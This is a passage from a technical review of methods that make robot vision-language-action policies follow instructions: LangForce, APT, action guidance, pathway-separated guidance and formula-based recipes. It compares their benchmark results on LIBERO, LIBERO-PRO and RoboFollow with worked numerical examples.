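- In the *posterior branch*, the order is image, instruction, trainable tokens. They summarise both.

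Both branches learn to predict the demonstrator's movement. Another term in the training objective rewards the model for predicting the instruction's words better with the trainable tokens than with the image alone. Only the posterior branch runs when the robot acts, so the method does not slow it down.

On SimplerEnv, the simulation that looks unlike the training recordings, LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, compared with 55.2% for the same model after ordinary training. Adding the trainable tokens without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On a real robot that had to put the named vegetable in its place, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinarily trained model in 71. These scores do not distinguish choosing the wrong object from mishandling the right one.

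The term in the code also differs from the one in the derivation. It uses the trainable tokens from the prior branch, which come from the image alone and so can't add any information about the instruction. The term may therefore help for another reason, such as exercising the model's language ability. Lian and colleagues report that their model could no longer converse coherently after ordinary robot training, but the LangForce version could.

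### APT: training the movement generator first

Xu and colleagues blame the movement generator's random starting values, so their method, APT, trains it in two stages. In the first, they keep the image-and-text model fixed and train half of the movement generator's layers to predict actions from images alone. In the second, they insert a new layer after each existing one, add the instruction as an input and train all the layers together. A gate at each layer, with a value between 0 and 1, limits how strongly the image-and-text model's output disturbs what the generator has learned.

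In simulated pick-and-place tasks, APT raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers, and from 34% to 58% when both objects and surroundings were unfamiliar. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16.

Zhang and colleagues also tested APT on LIBERO-PRO, and their results are much less favourable than those of Xu and colleagues. The table shows both teams' average success rates, in per cent, over the Spatial, Object and Goal sets. The figures from Xu and colleagues are for the better of their two versions.

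| Model | New request, Xu and colleagues | New request, Zhang and colleagues | Objects moved, Xu and colleagues | Objects moved, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.7 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| APT | 33.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 18.8 |

The teams nearly agree on how often APT carries out a new request, but their copies of π0.5 performed very differently. That difference explains most of the gap between their estimates of APT's advantage, which are 32 points and about 1 point. The pick-and-place comparison is better evidence for the method because Xu and colleagues kept the design the same and changed only the training stages.

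### Guidance: amplifying the effect of the instruction

*Guidance* leaves the trained policy unchanged and strengthens the instruction's influence while the robot acts. The reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

1. The probability of an action given the scene o and the instruction ℓ is proportional to P(a | o) × P(ℓ | a, o). The first factor describes what the robot tends to do in the scene. The second measures how well an action fits the instruction.
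2. Raising the second factor to a power ω greater than 1 gives the instruction more weight.
3. By Bayes' rule again, the second factor is proportional to P(a | o, ℓ) / P(a | o). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives log P(a | o) + ω [log P(a | o, ℓ) − log P(a | o)], plus a constant.
4. Both probabilities come from the policy, which runs once with the instruction and once without it.

Fang and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the movement itself in Counterfactual Action Guidance:

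guided action = blind action + ω × (instructed action − blind action).

This is exactly the centre of the distribution in step 3 if both sets of probabilities are bell curves of equal width, and a rule of thumb otherwise.

Suppose the drawer that a robot usually opens is at −10 cm and the requested one is at +10 cm. The robot aims at −8 cm without the instruction and at −2 cm with it, so the instruction moves the aim 6 cm toward the requested drawer. Guidance multiplies this shift by ω. With ω = 2, the guided aim is −8 + 2 × 6 = 4 cm. With ω = 3 it is 10 cm, which is the requested handle, and with ω = 4 it is 16 cm, which misses. If the instruction has no effect on the aim, no value of ω helps.

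SIMA, the video-game agent, applied guidance to the scores its network gives to possible actions. In its designers' tests, it performed noticeably worse without guidance, but still much better than the version trained without language.

Fang and colleagues took the blind action either from the same policy with its instruction removed, which needs no extra training, or from a separate policy trained without instructions. The table shows average results on LIBERO-CF, in per cent.

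| Model and guidance | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, separate blind policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| π0, none | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0, separate blind policy | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate blind policy | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

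Guidance was better at preventing the old task than at producing the new one. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate on the old task by 38 points but raised its success rate on the requested task by less than 2. Doing neither task is often better for the user than doing the wrong one, but the robot still has not done what they asked.

A few demonstrations can help more. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four rarer tasks and ran 40 trials per condition. Without guidance, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 trials, respectively. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30, so guidance and demonstrations worked well together.

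### Guiding each pathway separately

An instruction can pull the arm towards the wrong place, in which case amplifying the whole instruction makes the error worse. Zhang and colleagues found that two pathways conflict in π0.5, with the grounding pathway pulling the arm towards the object and the direct pathway pulling it towards the object's old location.

Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, measures the two effects by blocking each pathway in turn. Let v be the movement that the network normally predicts. The grounding effect g is v minus the prediction with the main camera's image tokens cut off from the object names. The direct effect d is v minus the prediction with the action tokens cut off from the instruction. The corrected movement is

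v + 5g − d.

Suppose an object has moved from −10 cm to +10 cm, and the robot aims at −5. Blocking the grounding pathway moves the aim to −7, so g is +2. Blocking the direct pathway instead moves it to 0, so d is −5. The corrected aim is −5 + 10 + 5 = 10, where the object is. If the robot would aim at −3 with no instruction, ordinary guidance with ω = 1.5 gives −3 + 1.5 × (−2) = −6, which is further from the object than the uncorrected aim of −5.

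In tests where a can of alphabet soup had been moved, Counterfactual Action Guidance reduced the number of times π0.5 reached it from 21 to 5 in 50 attempts. The table gives average success rates in per cent, using the version of the method that needs no extra training.

| Method | Original LIBERO tasks | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | LIBERO-PRO, new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
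| Counterfactual Action Guidance | 87.7 | 29.6 | 32.1 |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | 95.2 | 44.7 | 34.3 |

Separating the pathways helped most with moved objects, the failure it was designed to address. The two methods were nearly equal on new requests in LIBERO-CF, succeeding 18.2% and 17.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% for π0.5 alone. The researchers chose the multipliers 5 and 1 using some of the starting positions they later tested on, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

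The method also depends on what the policy has already learned. It raised successful reaches for a carton of milk from 0 to 46 out of 50. It made no difference for a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the policy only weakly connected the name to the right part of the image and there was no useful effect to amplify.

### Turning a recipe into a formula

Tuli and colleagues gave GATA its instructions in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen next or eventually. The agent learned from reward, so they could change both what it received and what it earned. For the potato recipe, the new version works like this:

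1. At the start of the game, the agent receives the formula "next, cookbook examined".
2. When it opens the cookbook, a hand-written program converts the recipe into conditions: eventually potato taken, and eventually potato chopped, and eventually potato fried, and eventually meal prepared, and eventually meal eaten.
3. After every move, the program uses GATA's graph of the game to check which conditions now hold, and deletes them. Once the agent has taken the potato, four conditions remain.
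4. The agent receives the shortened formula along with the game's text.

The formula leaves out steps such as fetching a knife, which the agent still has to discover.

The agent earns an extra point whenever it completes a formula. If it violates one, it loses a point and the episode ends. An "eventually" condition stays open until the agent meets it, so the agent can violate only the cookbook instruction. Opening the cookbook, which earned nothing in the original game, now earns a point immediately, and any other first move ends the game.

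The new agent completed far more of the harder games than the original GATA. Having to open the cookbook first cannot explain this alone, because the original did no better when the researchers forced it to do the same. The formula, the running list of what remains and the extra point for finishing could all have contributed. The extra point makes finishing a recipe more valuable even to an agent that cannot read the formula, and the comparison with the original GATA does not separate the effect of the extra point from the effects of the formula and the list.

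The method also leaves part of the language understanding to the hand-written program, which matches the recipe's words to conditions in the game. This is easy because TextWorld phrases its recipes predictably. Interpreting a request such as "make something light for supper" would require a much better program.

### Why several remedies failed on RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues tried several of these remedies on RoboFollow's Scene 2, where 16 training tasks share one starting scene. They also tried a stronger image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL, and trained it on questions about pictures alongside the robot demonstrations to preserve its understanding of language. The table gives intent scores in per cent, which measure whether the robot attempted the right task.

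| Policy | L0: as in training | L1: objects exchanged | L2: new instruction | L3: both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5 with guidance, ω = 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5 with guidance, ω = 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL policy | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL policy with questions about Scene 2 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

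None of the remedies closed the gap between L0 and the harder levels, and most lowered the scores. Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, compared with 1 of 20 for the model underlying π0.5, yet the policy built on Qwen3-VL did worse than π0.5 at every level. Recognising objects in a picture was evidently not enough to restore instruction-following. The two policies also differ in their earlier robot training and in how they generate movements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stronger model.

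The failure of guidance probably has to do with the blind action, which the policy predicts without its instruction. A policy trained on LIBERO usually has one habitual target in each scene, and guidance pushes the arm away from it. In Scene 2, a policy without its instruction must guess among 16 tasks. Suppose the robot already aims correctly at +10 cm when given the instruction, and its blind guess is −10 cm. With ω = 1.5, guidance moves the aim to −10 + 1.5 × 20 = 20 cm, past the object. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that noise dominates the difference between the predictions with and without the instruction, and they saw erratic movements.

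SIMA's tests also offered several tasks in each scene, and guidance helped there. This may be because SIMA's guidance adjusts the scores of all possible actions, while robot guidance extrapolates from particular movements. SIMA's guidance does no harm when the blind policy is evenly split between two actions. For example, if the instructed policy gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the formula in step 3 with ω = 1.5 raises it to 0.96.

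LangForce is meant for training data in which the scene alone reveals the task. RoboFollow's data do not have this problem, because a policy needs the instruction to do well in Scene 2 even at L0. The remaining fault is that policies treat a familiar phrase as a label for a place or a practised movement, and strengthening the connection between words and actions may strengthen those labels too. The LIBERO-PRO results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. Over all four task sets, LangForce carried out 21% of new requests, compared with about 1% for π0.5, but when objects had moved it succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 21% for π0.5. This evidence is weak because the two models differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues measured a far higher score for π0.5 on new requests.

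The studies also set different standards for success. Fang and colleagues tested whether guidance improved on the unaided policy. It did, although π0.5 still failed nearly four out of five requests on LIBERO-CF. Guo and colleagues tested whether a policy could handle new layouts and descriptions as well as familiar ones, which is a much harder standard to meet.

Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the developers of π0.7, a successor to π0.5, report stronger instruction-following after training on more diverse data and giving the model more context with each request. RoboFollow's comparison does not contradict this, because it fine-tuned each policy on 800 demonstrations of one scene and never varied the training layouts. Guo and colleagues did not test π0.7, so it is unknown whether the gains from its broader training would survive the same fine-tuning, or whether that training would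 raise the scores at L2 and L3.
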